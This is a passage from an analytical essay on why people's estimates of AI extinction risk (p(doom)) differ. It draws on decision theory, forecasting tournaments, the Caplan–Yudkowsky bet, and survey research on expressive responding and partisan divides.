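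Someone who objects to the lack of consent may think even a good gamble is wrong. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses the danger through the human right to life. It notes that the ban on taking life applies directly only to people acting for a state, so a case against private companies has to rely on a government's duty to regulate them. It adds that AI could help fulfil the same right by improving health. The consent objection therefore also applies to a pause in AI development, because patients who die during the pause did not consent to that risk.

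Defenders of a pause usually reply that killing people is worse than failing to save them. But a government that enforces a pause does more than fail to save them, because it stops others from developing a cure. And if every risk required unanimous consent, nobody could fly a plane over a city. People accept such risks because they are small and because survivors can claim compensation, whereas extinction would leave no one to compensate.

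If a few people must decide for everyone, they need to know whose attitude to risk to use. Pettigrew describes eight climbers who are roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. They agree on the probabilities and on how good or bad each outcome would be, but five would go on and three would turn back. Their leader has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, even though most would go on. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak proposed the stricter rule that anyone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk they don't know should assume the most cautious attitude "within reason".

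Pettigrew considers this too strict, since even a one-in-a-million chance that the person would object could rule out a risk. He would give cautious people extra weight without giving them a veto. He points out that a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens think them too dangerous. His compromise seems more workable for AI, but it doesn't settle how much extra weight cautious people should get.

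### When nobody knows the probability

Ines and Tomas may both say 10% but mean different things by it. Tomas might treat the figure like a rate calculated from years of medical records. Ines might think anything from 2% to 30% is reasonable, and say 10% only because someone asked for a single number.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that this difference can affect people's choices. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No credence about the second urn can explain this, because these people would have to think that red and black each had less than a 50% chance, although one of them is certain to come up. Economists call this preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion.

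One way to model this is to judge each option by the worst probability in the range. If building has utility 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, Ines would assume the 30% risk and value building at 0.70, while Tomas would value it at 0.90. If abstaining is worth 0.85 for certain, he would build and she would abstain. If abstaining is uncertain too and could be worth as little as 0.60, she would also build.

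Research could settle this dispute without changing anyone's p(doom). If it narrowed the reasonable range to 8–12%, Ines would still say 10%, but her worst case for building would rise to 0.88, and she would change her mind.

A well-known argument against ambiguity aversion does not apply to AI risk. The argument is that a person can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on. The chance of winning is then exactly half, whatever the second urn contains, so there is no reason to pay extra to bet on the first. This works only because the person can bet on either colour, whereas nobody can choose to have humanity win if AI turns out to be deadly.

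*What is risk aversion* calls the attitudes that Allais and Ellsberg identified "not obviously irrational". That seems right for Ines. But always assuming the worst probability is hard to defend, because one far-fetched estimate at the edge of the range could then determine the whole decision. She would need to explain why the range includes 30% but not 60%, which is partly an argument about evidence.

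### Whether values can be reasoned about

Many philosophers object that Stevenson gave up on reason too early. People often test a principle by working out what it implies in particular cases, and revise it if they can't accept the result. John Rawls called the goal of this process reflective equilibrium. Jones reasons this way when he rejects a γ of 1 or less because it would justify almost any risk for infinite wealth. Shulman and Thornley do the same when they object to the sacrifices that counting all future people would require.

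Stevenson could reply that such an argument works only on people who dislike its conclusion. Someone who would accept a 99% chance of extinction in return for infinite wealth need not have made any mistake about facts or logic. A moral realist would say that this person is wrong about what is worth having. Neither reply is much help in persuading such a person, but few people are so single-minded. Tomas may want AI to cure the sick and also believe that doctors should not experiment on people without their consent. If Ines points out the tension between these views, he has a reason to reconsider them even though he has learned nothing new about AI.

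Thinking about Pettigrew's argument may not bring Ines and Tomas any closer. It shows that if his probabilities are right, then moderate caution, his way of adding up happiness, and a wish to prevent extinction cannot all be right. He does not say which to abandon. Ines might decide that morality involves more than total happiness, while Tomas might decide that people should be less cautious. Both would have followed the argument correctly, but they would still disagree about whether to build.

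## How values can influence the stated number

When Ines and Tomas shared a p(doom) but wanted different policies, their values affected only what they did with the number. Values can also affect the number itself, or an observer's guess at it. A difference in attitude can then look like a disagreement about how likely doom is.

### What choices reveal

Anyone can say "20%" without consequence, so economists often prefer to infer what people believe from what they do. Suppose Ines has a credence of 20% in doom and rates the loss at 1, while Tomas has a credence of 2% and rates the loss at 10, perhaps because he counts future generations and she doesn't. Each expects a loss of 0.2. A policy that removed half the risk would be worth 0.1 to both of them, so they would pay the same amount for it. Their choices reveal only the product of probability and stakes, which many different pairs of numbers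 share. Economists call this an identification problem. An observer who knew their action thresholds could tell them apart, since Tomas's is a tenth of Ines's, but thresholds are no easier to observe than credences.

The usual solution is to keep the prize the same and vary only the odds. A researcher could offer Ines a choice between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of ten, then change the number of red balls until she has no preference. If that happens at three, her credence in rain is 30%. How much she likes money doesn't matter, because the prize is $100 either way.

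This works only if $100 is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. An ice-cream seller is short of money when it rains, so the rain ticket is more attractive to her than its odds alone would make it. Let p be a person's credence in an event, and let m be how many times more a dollar is worth to her if the event happens than if it doesn't. The most she should pay for a ticket that returns $1 if the event happens is

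price = pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p)

When m is 1, the price equals the ice-cream seller's credence. If her credence is 20% and a dollar matters twice as much to her after a wet day, she should pay 33 cents. Someone with a credence of 33% and no stake in the weather should pay the same amount.

Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in the 1980s that an expert's answers can depend on what else the expert stands to gain or lose, as well as on the payments for answering (*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 2012). This can be avoided only if the expert's fortune, apart from those payments, does not depend on the event. Few people who work on AI meet that condition. Some own shares in AI companies, and others have jobs that exist because AI might be dangerous.

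Extinction is the extreme case of what economists call state-dependent utility, in which the value of something depends on what happens. Nobody can spend money after humanity has died out, so m is 0, and the price of an extinction ticket is 0 for anyone who isn't completely certain of extinction. Roman Yampolskiy, who puts p(doom) at 99.99%, should therefore pay no more for a ticket than Yann LeCun, who thinks a nuclear holocaust is much more likely than extinction from AI.

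Forecasting contests have the same difficulty. Many use the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an ordinary event, this rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20% and 0.20 for reporting 0%. But no one would be left to score the forecast after extinction, so a forecaster who reports 0% gets a perfect score whenever the forecast is scored.

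### Bets and contests that pay in advance

A sceptic can bet with someone who expects the world to end by paying them first, since they can still enjoy the money before then. The economist Bryan Caplan (2017), who called Eliezer Yudkowsky's fear of AI "fanciful", made such a bet by sending him $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the world has not ended if biological humans are still alive on its surface.

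The bet is also a loan. If the world survives, Yudkowsky will have borrowed $100 for 13 years at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Whether those terms appeal to someone depends on the interest rate they can get elsewhere as well as on their p(doom).

| Interest rate available elsewhere, above inflation | Credence at which the bet breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

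If both men could borrow and invest at 2% and cared only about the money, the bet would show that Yudkowsky's credence in doom by 2030 was above 35% and Caplan's below, but not whether Yudkowsky's was 36% or 99%. Someone whose bank charged more than 5.5% above inflation could take Yudkowsky's side of the bet while believing that AI was harmless.

It is also unclear whether people make these bets for the money. Caplan writes that his own perfect record in public bets impressed Yudkowsky. He also says that none of Yudkowsky's many followers tried to make the same bet until Greg Colbourn did. Colbourn made another such bet with a sceptic, who paid the €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Colbourn wanted a sum large enough to have an impact, so the bet was partly a form of campaigning. The followers who didn't bet may have doubted the forecast, or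 they may have had no use for an expensive loan.

Forecasters can also be paid while they are alive by scoring them against one another. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and paying each forecaster for predicting the other group's median answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. All three could lazily answer zero and win. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will research the question thoroughly whatever they do, they can match her only by doing the same.

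Karger and colleagues tried the method on ten questions whose answers would soon be known, about oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases on 30 June 2021, among other topics. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. The first competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, the second competed for $100 prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win the same prizes only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of guesses, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better than rewarding a match.

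The argument for the method assumes that everyone who works hard on a question expects the others to reach the same answer. But among people who have thought hard about AI risk, some estimate 0.1% and others 50%, and everybody knows it. A forecaster who suspects that the other group is too gloomy or too complacent does best by predicting that group's mistaken answer. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on choosing forecasters with good track records. But a track record on elections and oil prices is weak evidence that someone's hopes and fears won't affect their view of extinction.

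The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, explains that forecasters gave their own long-run probabilities and also predicted the superforecasters' and experts' answers. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Among the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores, the medians were 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts.

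If people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting the world, these results support the low numbers. But the top fifth of the experts were just five people. The superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

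Reciprocal scoring avoids the problem that nobody would be alive to collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose using it to judge which safety measures would achieve most. But in the tournament, the score depended on predicting other people's answers, so forecasters had no direct incentive to be honest about their own. And if a whole group shares an attitude that distorts its estimates, the members who know the group best will still score well.

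### When one mistake is worse than the other

People who give a probability may mind being wrong in one direction more than the other, even with no money involved. The psychologists Elke Weber and Denis Hilton found signs of this in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990). In one experiment, according to *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people considered a doctor who used a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer, and estimated the probability the doctor had in mind.

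Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, reports that when people put a number on a doctor's words, most gave a higher number for stomach trouble than for skin cancer, because stomach trouble is more common. But people who thought they were equally likely to get either gave the higher number for cancer. Weber's explanation is that underestimating a risk of cancer could be fatal, while overestimating it might mean some unnecessary check-ups. However, these people may have given the higher number because they suspected that doctors soften bad news. A later experiment by other psychologists found the opposite effect, with lower numbers for the more severe conditions.

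Weber sees the same mechanism in a study of used cars. People received several estimates of a car's price and had to judge its true value. Those acting for the buyer gave more weight to the low estimates, and those acting for the seller to the high ones. In her worked example, a buyer given estimates of $1,800 and $2,300 values the car at $2,025, while a seller given the same estimates values it at $2,275. Someone who hears 1% from one AI expert and 20% from another could combine them in the same way.

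Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn published a cleaner test in 2009, in which everyone could see the true probability. They showed people an orchard as a grid of over 2,000 coloured cells, one for each tree and too many to count quickly. Some trees bore bad apples. Everyone saw the same grids, but some people read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and others that they were merely sour. Everyone then estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter would get a bad apple if she picked one at random. The people who had read about poison gave estimates a few percentage points higher. The first experiment used answers from only 73 people, but two more, with 100 and 227, found a similar difference.

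The effect disappeared when Harris changed the story. In the new version, a bomber low on fuel had to drop its bomb, which would land either harmlessly in a river or on the ground beside it. People gave about the same probability that it would hit the ground whether the ground was a crowded city or empty fields. One possible reason is that nobody in the story could control where the bomb fell, whereas the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard.

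To test this, the researchers returned to the orchard and made the apples poisonous for everyone. Some people read that the farmer had run out of ways to protect his daughter. Others read that he was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which might itself hurt her, and wanted their estimate to help him decide. The second group gave higher estimates, except when nearly all the trees were poisonous. In a last experiment, about debris falling from training flights, people gave higher estimates for a town than for wasteland only when the air force wanted the figure in order to choose a site. (The overall test for this pattern was not statistically significant, but the comparisons that the researchers had planned supported it.)

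A terrible outcome seems to raise people's estimates mainly when someone might act on those estimates. This is usually the case when people state a p(doom) in public, since their listeners could slow AI down or leave it alone. The experiments don't show whether people believed the higher numbers they gave. A person advising the farmer might privately think 50% and answer 55% to be on the safe side.

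A few percentage points can't account for the gap between 0.1% and 50%. But the people in these experiments could look at the trees, and cautious people have far more room to adjust an estimate when there is nothing to look at. Suppose Ines and Tomas both think the risk could reasonably be anywhere from 0 to 20%, with no figure in that range more plausible than another. If they minded errors in both directions equally, they would both say 10%. But Ines thinks understating the risk is nine times as bad as overstating it by the same amount, and Tomas thinks the reverse. She minimises the expected harm from error by saying 18%, and he does so by saying 2%. At 18%, she is nine times as likely to be too high as too low, which offsets the greater harm she sees in understating the risk.

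Their figures differ by a factor of nine, although they believe exactly the same things about AI. If Ines uses her 18% in the rule for judging policies, she will count her caution twice, once in the probability and again in the size of the loss.

The 2022 tournament's results may partly reflect a general caution like hers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who estimated higher risks from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from biological threats and nuclear weapons. A cautious temperament could produce this pattern, but so could a belief that civilisation is fragile.

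### Whether experts can leave values out

One possible remedy is for experts to report probabilities and let decision-makers weigh the consequences. In the 1950s, the American philosophers Richard Rudner and Richard Jeffrey disagreed about whether scientists can do this.

Rudner argued in "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953) that scientists can't avoid making value judgments in their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

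Jeffrey replied in "Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses" (1956) that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can assign probabilities and let other people act on them. He pointed out that the same hypothesis can matter to many different decisions, so no single standard of proof would suit them all. A vaccine with a given probability of being contaminated might be safe enough to give to monkeys but not to children.

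Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has thereby accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough. That doesn't seem right, because someone can be fairly confident of rain without having accepted any hypothesis about their own confidence. Similarly, Hubinger could express a credence about extinction without making a claim about himself.

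Rudner's argument is much stronger when people have no definite credence to report. Before Ines can state a p(doom), she has to decide which arguments to consider, whose judgment to trust and when to stop thinking. She may then have to pick one number from a range of figures that seem about equally reasonable, which is how she arrived at 18% and Tomas at 2%. The philosopher Katie Steele made a related point in 2012 about scientists who advise governments. They often have to fit their opinions into a few standard categories, such as "likely" and "very likely", and when an opinion doesn't fit neatly they need to consider which mistake would be worse.

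Giving a range helps. If Ines and Tomas had both answered "0 to 20%", nobody would have mistaken a difference in their values for a difference in their forecasts. But forecasters still have to decide where the range ends, and a cautious person may include frightening possibilities that others would leave out. Jeffrey's division of labour is therefore worth aiming for, although nobody estimating p(doom) can fully achieve it. Forecasters can at least try to give the middle of their range and say that they have not added a safety margin.

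### Avoiding the evidence

People can also keep an unwelcome probability low by not looking into it. In his post of October 2026, Gowers admits that part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking hard about extinction from AI. He worried that doing so would force him to face moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk.

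He remembers treating Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* the same way. He had heard that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian, so he never read it and went on eating meat with only slight discomfort. For similar reasons, he put off reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book about AI. When he finally read it, he finished it within 24 hours and thought it was better than he had expected.

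Gowers describes avoiding the evidence, not misjudging evidence he had seen. He now thinks that people familiar with the subject had long ago answered his arguments against the risk. His account fits psychologists' finding that wishful thinking is surprisingly hard to produce in a laboratory. When Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu collected about 1,300 probability judgments in the 1990s, people rated good outcomes as more probable than neutral ones in only 30% of them. Bar-Hillel and Budescu suggested that what looks like wishful thinking in ordinary life may be "an unbiased evaluation of a biased body of evidence".

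Such avoidance may weaken once people have already done much of what a belief would require of them. Gowers eventually ate much less meat because of climate change, and then found that he cared more about the animals too. His memory alone can't establish this explanation, and he doesn't draw the conclusion himself. But if it is right, an engineer who thinks a 20% risk would oblige them to resign has a stronger motive to avoid the subject than one who thinks they could stay and work on safety. Gowers began to think harder about the risk when he agreed to join the advisory panel of Jacob Tsimerman's institute.

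Many people suspect those who work on AI of believing whatever suits their careers. If the risk is high, employees of AI companies may have to give up well-paid work that they enjoy, and if it is low, safety researchers may lose their funding and their sense of purpose. Both groups may also want to be loyal to their colleagues. However, a finding that safety researchers give higher numbers than engineers would not show that either group was biased, because people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into safety research.

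It is more informative to ask whether someone held the belief before taking the job, or has stated it against their own interests. Hubinger's figure makes his own employer harder to defend, and Jacob Coxon gave up his job. But a critic can always find another motive. Tsimerman's move from mathematics to AI safety looks like a sacrifice, but he said that he saw little future in the kind of research he liked, so the critic could reply that he had been looking for something else. If he had stayed in mathematics, the same critic could have said that he couldn't bear to leave it. A motive is a good reason to check what evidence a person has ignored, but it doesn't show that their number is wrong.

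In most of Stevenson's examples, such as the child and the live coal, beliefs influence attitudes. He knew that attitudes also influence beliefs, and mentioned wishful thinking in *Ethics and Language*. This complicates the test of imagining Tomas's credence rising while his values stay the same. Even if he would then support a pause, his credence may be 5% partly because he dreads giving up his work. In that case, his disagreement in belief with Ines comes partly from an attitude. Better evidence might change his mind if he is willing to look at it. Ines may be just as reluctant to read anything suggesting that her years of campaigning were unnecessary.

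## Group allegiance and stated probabilities

Ines has spent years campaigning with people who put p(doom) near 50%, and she says 50%, while Tomas works with engineers who say 5%, and he says 5%. Friends and colleagues can influence what a person actually believes, so Ines and Tomas may really disagree about AI even though their numbers match those of their groups. If they were being insincere, the numbers would only signal group allegiance.

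### Three kinds of group influence

Ines might privately put the risk at 10% but say 50% because that is what people on her side say, which is called expressive responding. If Tomas also believes 10% but says 5% out of loyalty to his colleagues, they agree about the risk even though their stated probabilities differ.

She might instead have absorbed her belief from the people around her. She hears their arguments every week, rarely hears a good reply, and would find it awkward to think they were all wrong. She may have little justification for her 50%, but she does believe it, so her disagreement with Tomas is real.

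Or she might defer to her friends because she has good reason to think they know more than she does. Most people believe on this basis that smoking causes cancer. How much her friends' agreement should count depends on whether they reached their views separately. Suppose Ines would say 10% on her own, and each friend's alarm is twice as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Three friends who worked it out independently should raise her credence to 47%. If two of them copied the third, she should go no higher than 18%.

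Absorption and deference can be hard to tell apart, even for Ines. If she is deferring, she should give the same weight to equally well-informed people outside her circle. She should also lower her estimate if she discovers that all her friends relied on the same blog post.

People can also give insincere answers for reasons other than loyalty. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes several states of mind that might lead someone to call a chatbot conscious. In "allegiance affirmation", people say it to support a group, and may keep saying it where most listeners disagree. In "conformist affirmation", they give whatever answer seems to be expected in the setting. Asked for p(doom), a conformist might say 20% at an AI safety conference and 1% at a start-up's launch party, while a loyal campaigner would say 50% at both. Peters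 proposes these categories for researchers to test and does not estimate how common they are.

### How political scientists test for insincerity

Researchers usually can't tell a lie from a mistake, so they look for questions that nobody could honestly get wrong. In January 2017 President Trump's press secretary claimed that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs plainly showed a bigger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (Schaffner and Luks, 2017) describes a survey of 1,388 American adults within three days of the ceremony. Half of them saw the two photographs and were asked which had more people. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the wrong photograph, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of nonvoters. Since anyone could see the right answer, Schaffner and Luks concluded that some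 Trump voters answered wrongly to show support for him. PsyPost (2024) reports a later study in which more Republicans than Democrats again chose the wrong photograph.

The other half of the sample had to match each photograph to its inauguration. Of the Trump voters, 41% were wrong, compared with 8% of Clinton voters and 21% of nonvoters. But someone who had never seen the pictures could honestly guess that their own candidate had drawn the bigger crowd. A wide gap between two groups may therefore include many sincere guesses when the answer isn't obvious.

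Another method is to pay people for correct answers, on the theory that they are less tempted to cheer for their side when it costs them money. John Bullock and colleagues published the best-known experiments of this kind in 2015. The results below are from *Expressive Survey Responding*, a critical review of the field by Malka and Adelman. Each figure is the average gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, as a percentage of the answer scale.

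| | No payment | Reward for correct answers | Reward for correct answers and "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 11.8% | 5.3% | Not tried |
| Second study | 14.5% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| One question on unemployment | 36.6% | 23.4% | 14.4% |

In the first two studies, rewarding correct answers removed more than half of the gap between the parties' answers. The reward in the first study was entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. Bullock and colleagues took this to mean that surveys exaggerate how far the parties disagree about facts.

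Malka and Adelman doubt that the experiments show so much insincerity. Most of the questions were about matters on which the parties differed little, such as the amount of government spending on debt. The rewards narrowed the gap without making people's answers more accurate. Some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In the last column, an uncertain Republican could collect the money by choosing "don't know", which counted as the middle of the scale. Without that offer, the same person might have given an honest best guess that happened to favour their party.

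Other researchers have tested more heated subjects, with mixed results. Adam Berinsky tried several non-monetary ways of encouraging honesty on questions about Obama's religion and the federal government's alleged involvement in the 9/11 attacks. None changed the share of people who endorsed the falsehood that suited their party. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar offered payment on subjects such as illegal voting in the 2016 election, where the partisan gaps were mostly between 30 and 50 percentage points. Payment shrank the gaps by about a third, but it made no difference when they asked about COVID-19.

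Studies of more recent elections have mostly found that people sincerely hold the beliefs they report. Graham and Yair (2023) used requests for honesty, bets on future events and other methods to study the belief that fraud cost Trump the 2020 election, and found very little expressive responding. Northwestern University's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?* reports a similar conclusion from a survey that questioned people eight times during and after the same election. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, describes evidence that Democrats and Republicans sincerely disagreed about the economy after the 2024 election.

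The political scientist Matthew Graham has since reanalysed 44 studies covering 242 questions. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* reports that methods meant to reduce expressive responding narrowed the gap between the parties by about 25% on average. Strong partisans were no more prone to expressive responding than weak ones. The 25% may not all be insincerity, because paying people for correct answers can also make them think harder. Someone who dislikes the president might sincerely answer that unemployment is high, then remember, with money at stake, that local shops are hiring. On the other hand, a dollar or two may not be enough to make a committed partisan give up a false answer.

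An answer can express loyalty and be sincere. Malka and Adelman also argue that even an insincere answer reveals something important, because the loyalty behind it still guides what people do. In Bullock's data, answers given without payment predicted people's votes better than answers given for money. Malka and Adelman cite other research in which partisans accepted bad economic news about their own side's government, then held that government less responsible for the economy.

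If Ines and Tomas behave in the same way, her public 50% could predict her vote on a pause better than her private 10%. If Tomas had to concede that 5% was too low, he might still oppose the pause for a new reason. But predicting her vote better doesn't make 50% her credence. An observer who wants to find out whether two people disagree about the risk needs to know what each believes, even if something else predicts their behaviour better.

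### Applying the tests to p(doom)

No question about p(doom) has as obvious an answer as the question about the crowd photographs. A researcher could instead show people two simple charts of accidents involving AI and ask which shows more accidents. Anyone who misread the charts in their own side's favour would probably be expressing support for that side. But this would not show how far that person's stated p(doom) was from their real credence.

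Another method, the list experiment, doesn't require a correct answer. Some people see four statements, and others see the same four plus "AI is more than 10% likely to cause human extinction this century". Everyone reports only how many they agree with, so nobody reveals their view of any single statement. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 30% of the second group agree with the added statement. If 45% agree when asked directly, some of them may be exaggerating.

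The second method is to let people express their loyalty separately. A diner who hated the food may call the service terrible too, to complain about the meal, but might rate the waiter more fairly after first rating the food. Some people may give a high p(doom) because they want to say that AI companies are reckless. Researchers could let a random half of respondents say so first, and see whether that half gave lower numbers. According to Malka and Adelman, when Gregory Huber and Omer Yair used this method on ratings of people's attractiveness, one version halved Democrats' bias in favour of their own party.

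| Test | Version for p(doom) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious answer | Ask which of two charts shows more AI accidents | Does not measure exaggeration in p(doom) |
| Request for honesty | Ask a random half to promise to give their real estimate | People who want to signal can ignore it |
| List experiment | Add a statement about extinction to some people's lists | Needs a large sample |
| Separate outlet for loyalty | Let a random half criticise or praise AI companies first | May change what people think about before answering |
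| Change of audience | Tell a random half that everyone will see their names and numbers | People may think harder before answering in public |

Varying the audience would work well at conferences, where people often know which side the others are on. If people gave higher probabilities under their own names than anonymously at a gathering of AI safety campaigners, but lower ones at a gathering of AI investors, some of them would probably be adjusting their answers to please the audience.

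Payment for accuracy is the hardest method to adapt. Nobody could collect after an extinction, and even for a catastrophe that people survived, the researchers might have to wait until 2100 to find out who was right. The financial penalty for exaggerating a small risk is also small. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for a dishonest forecast is the square of the gap between the forecast and the forecaster's real credence. If a perfect score earns $100 and the worst possible score earns nothing, someone who believes 50% and says 90% loses $16 on average, while someone who believes 1% and says 10% loses 81 cents, which many people would happily give up to stay loyal to their friends.

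Researchers could instead pay for accurate forecasts about the near future, such as whether AI will cause a disaster that kills 50 people by the end of next year. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did something similar for COVID-19, in a study that Malka and Adelman describe. In April 2020 Democrats predicted more cases that month than Republicans did, and offering payment for accuracy did not shrink the gap. Phone location data also showed less social distancing in Republican-voting counties, so people seemed to believe their forecasts. But in the same study, payment greatly reduced the gap in predictions of public approval for Trump's handling of the pandemic. Honest forecasts about next year would therefore not prove that people were honest about extinction.

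An experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews gives some reason to expect insincerity when people state a p(doom) in public. They paid people for correct answers to political questions, basing the payment either on each person's own answer or on a majority vote. The parties' answers were about 13 percentage points apart when people voted and 5 points apart when each person's answer decided their own payment. Someone who posts a p(doom) is more like a voter in that experiment, because one person's number seldom changes what happens to AI.

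No published experiment appears to have tested directly for expressive responding on AI risk. There is evidence that high or low estimates cluster in particular groups, but clusters would also form if people absorbed beliefs from those around them, reasonably deferred to others, or chose friends who already agreed with them.

### Political party

Several American surveys compare responses by party or ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) show a growing divide, while a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison found almost none. Another YouGov survey asked about technology in general.

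| Survey answer | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 | 42% | 45% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2026 | 61% | 44% |
| AI risks are very serious, September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society, July 2026 | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Concerned that some technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% |

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's figures are compatible with YouGov's. Nearly everyone in both parties thinks AI carries some risk, but Democrats are much more likely to call it very serious. None of these surveys asked for a probability, so they can't show how far apart the parties' estimates of p(doom) are.

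Concern among liberals rose by 19 points in three years, while concern among conservatives hardly changed. Insincere signalling could explain this if voicing worry about AI had become a way to oppose a Republican government. Absorbed belief could explain it if liberals had heard more warnings from politicians and journalists they trust, and deference could if they had good reason for that trust. The figures give no reason to prefer one explanation over the others.

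The change might also have little to do with loyalty. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats are now less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Anyone who expects weaker regulation should also expect more danger, even if their view of the technology stays the same. But conservatives did not become noticeably less worried when their own party took office, so trust in the government can't fully explain the change.

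Concern about extinction is also too common to reliably signal allegiance to either party. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that worries about AI are shared across parties. Party may matter more for policy preferences. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that party was strongly correlated with preferences about AI policy in surveys of American local officials from 2022 and 2023. But a policy preference isn't an estimate of risk, so that result supports none of the three explanations.

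*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters. In the poll, 27% considered extinction from AI likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters considered extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two. Peters describes a similar mismatch among conservatives who called Obama the antichrist but did not panic. People who think extinction is likely might doubt that politicians can prevent it, or might never have considered what their answer implies. The gap suggests that many of them hold the belief lightly, but not that they were signalling loyalty to a group.

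### Profession and community

Working in technology seems to make little difference to whether people worry that it will end humanity. In YouGov's survey about technology in general, 43% of those who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that some technology would do so, compared with 41% of all adults. The industry group includes people who have nothing to do with AI.

AI researchers aren't all on one side either. Some of the loudest warnings come from people who build AI, but Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers which suggests that most are not focused on existential risk. Researchers who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Another survey was sent to about 20,000 researchers, and half of respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe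 disempowerment at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined to take part because many questions took what he called the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics did the same, the survey would overstate researchers' worry even if every respondent was sincere.

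Dietterich's objection also suggests that the question itself can seem to belong to one camp. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, describes the online argument as increasingly tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". A p(doom) is short and easy to compare, so it would be a convenient way to show allegiance in such an argument. But a sign of allegiance can also be sincere, as a crucifix presumably is for most people who wear one. The AI safety worker who recalled giving a p(doom) based on "vibes" comes closest to admitting insincerity, but one person's memory is not enough to show that others do the same.

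The same survey found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. People who spend time with AI safety researchers may absorb both their concepts and their worries. Experts may also have been persuaded by good arguments, or those who were already worried may have chosen to read more. Insincerity would not obviously explain the pattern.

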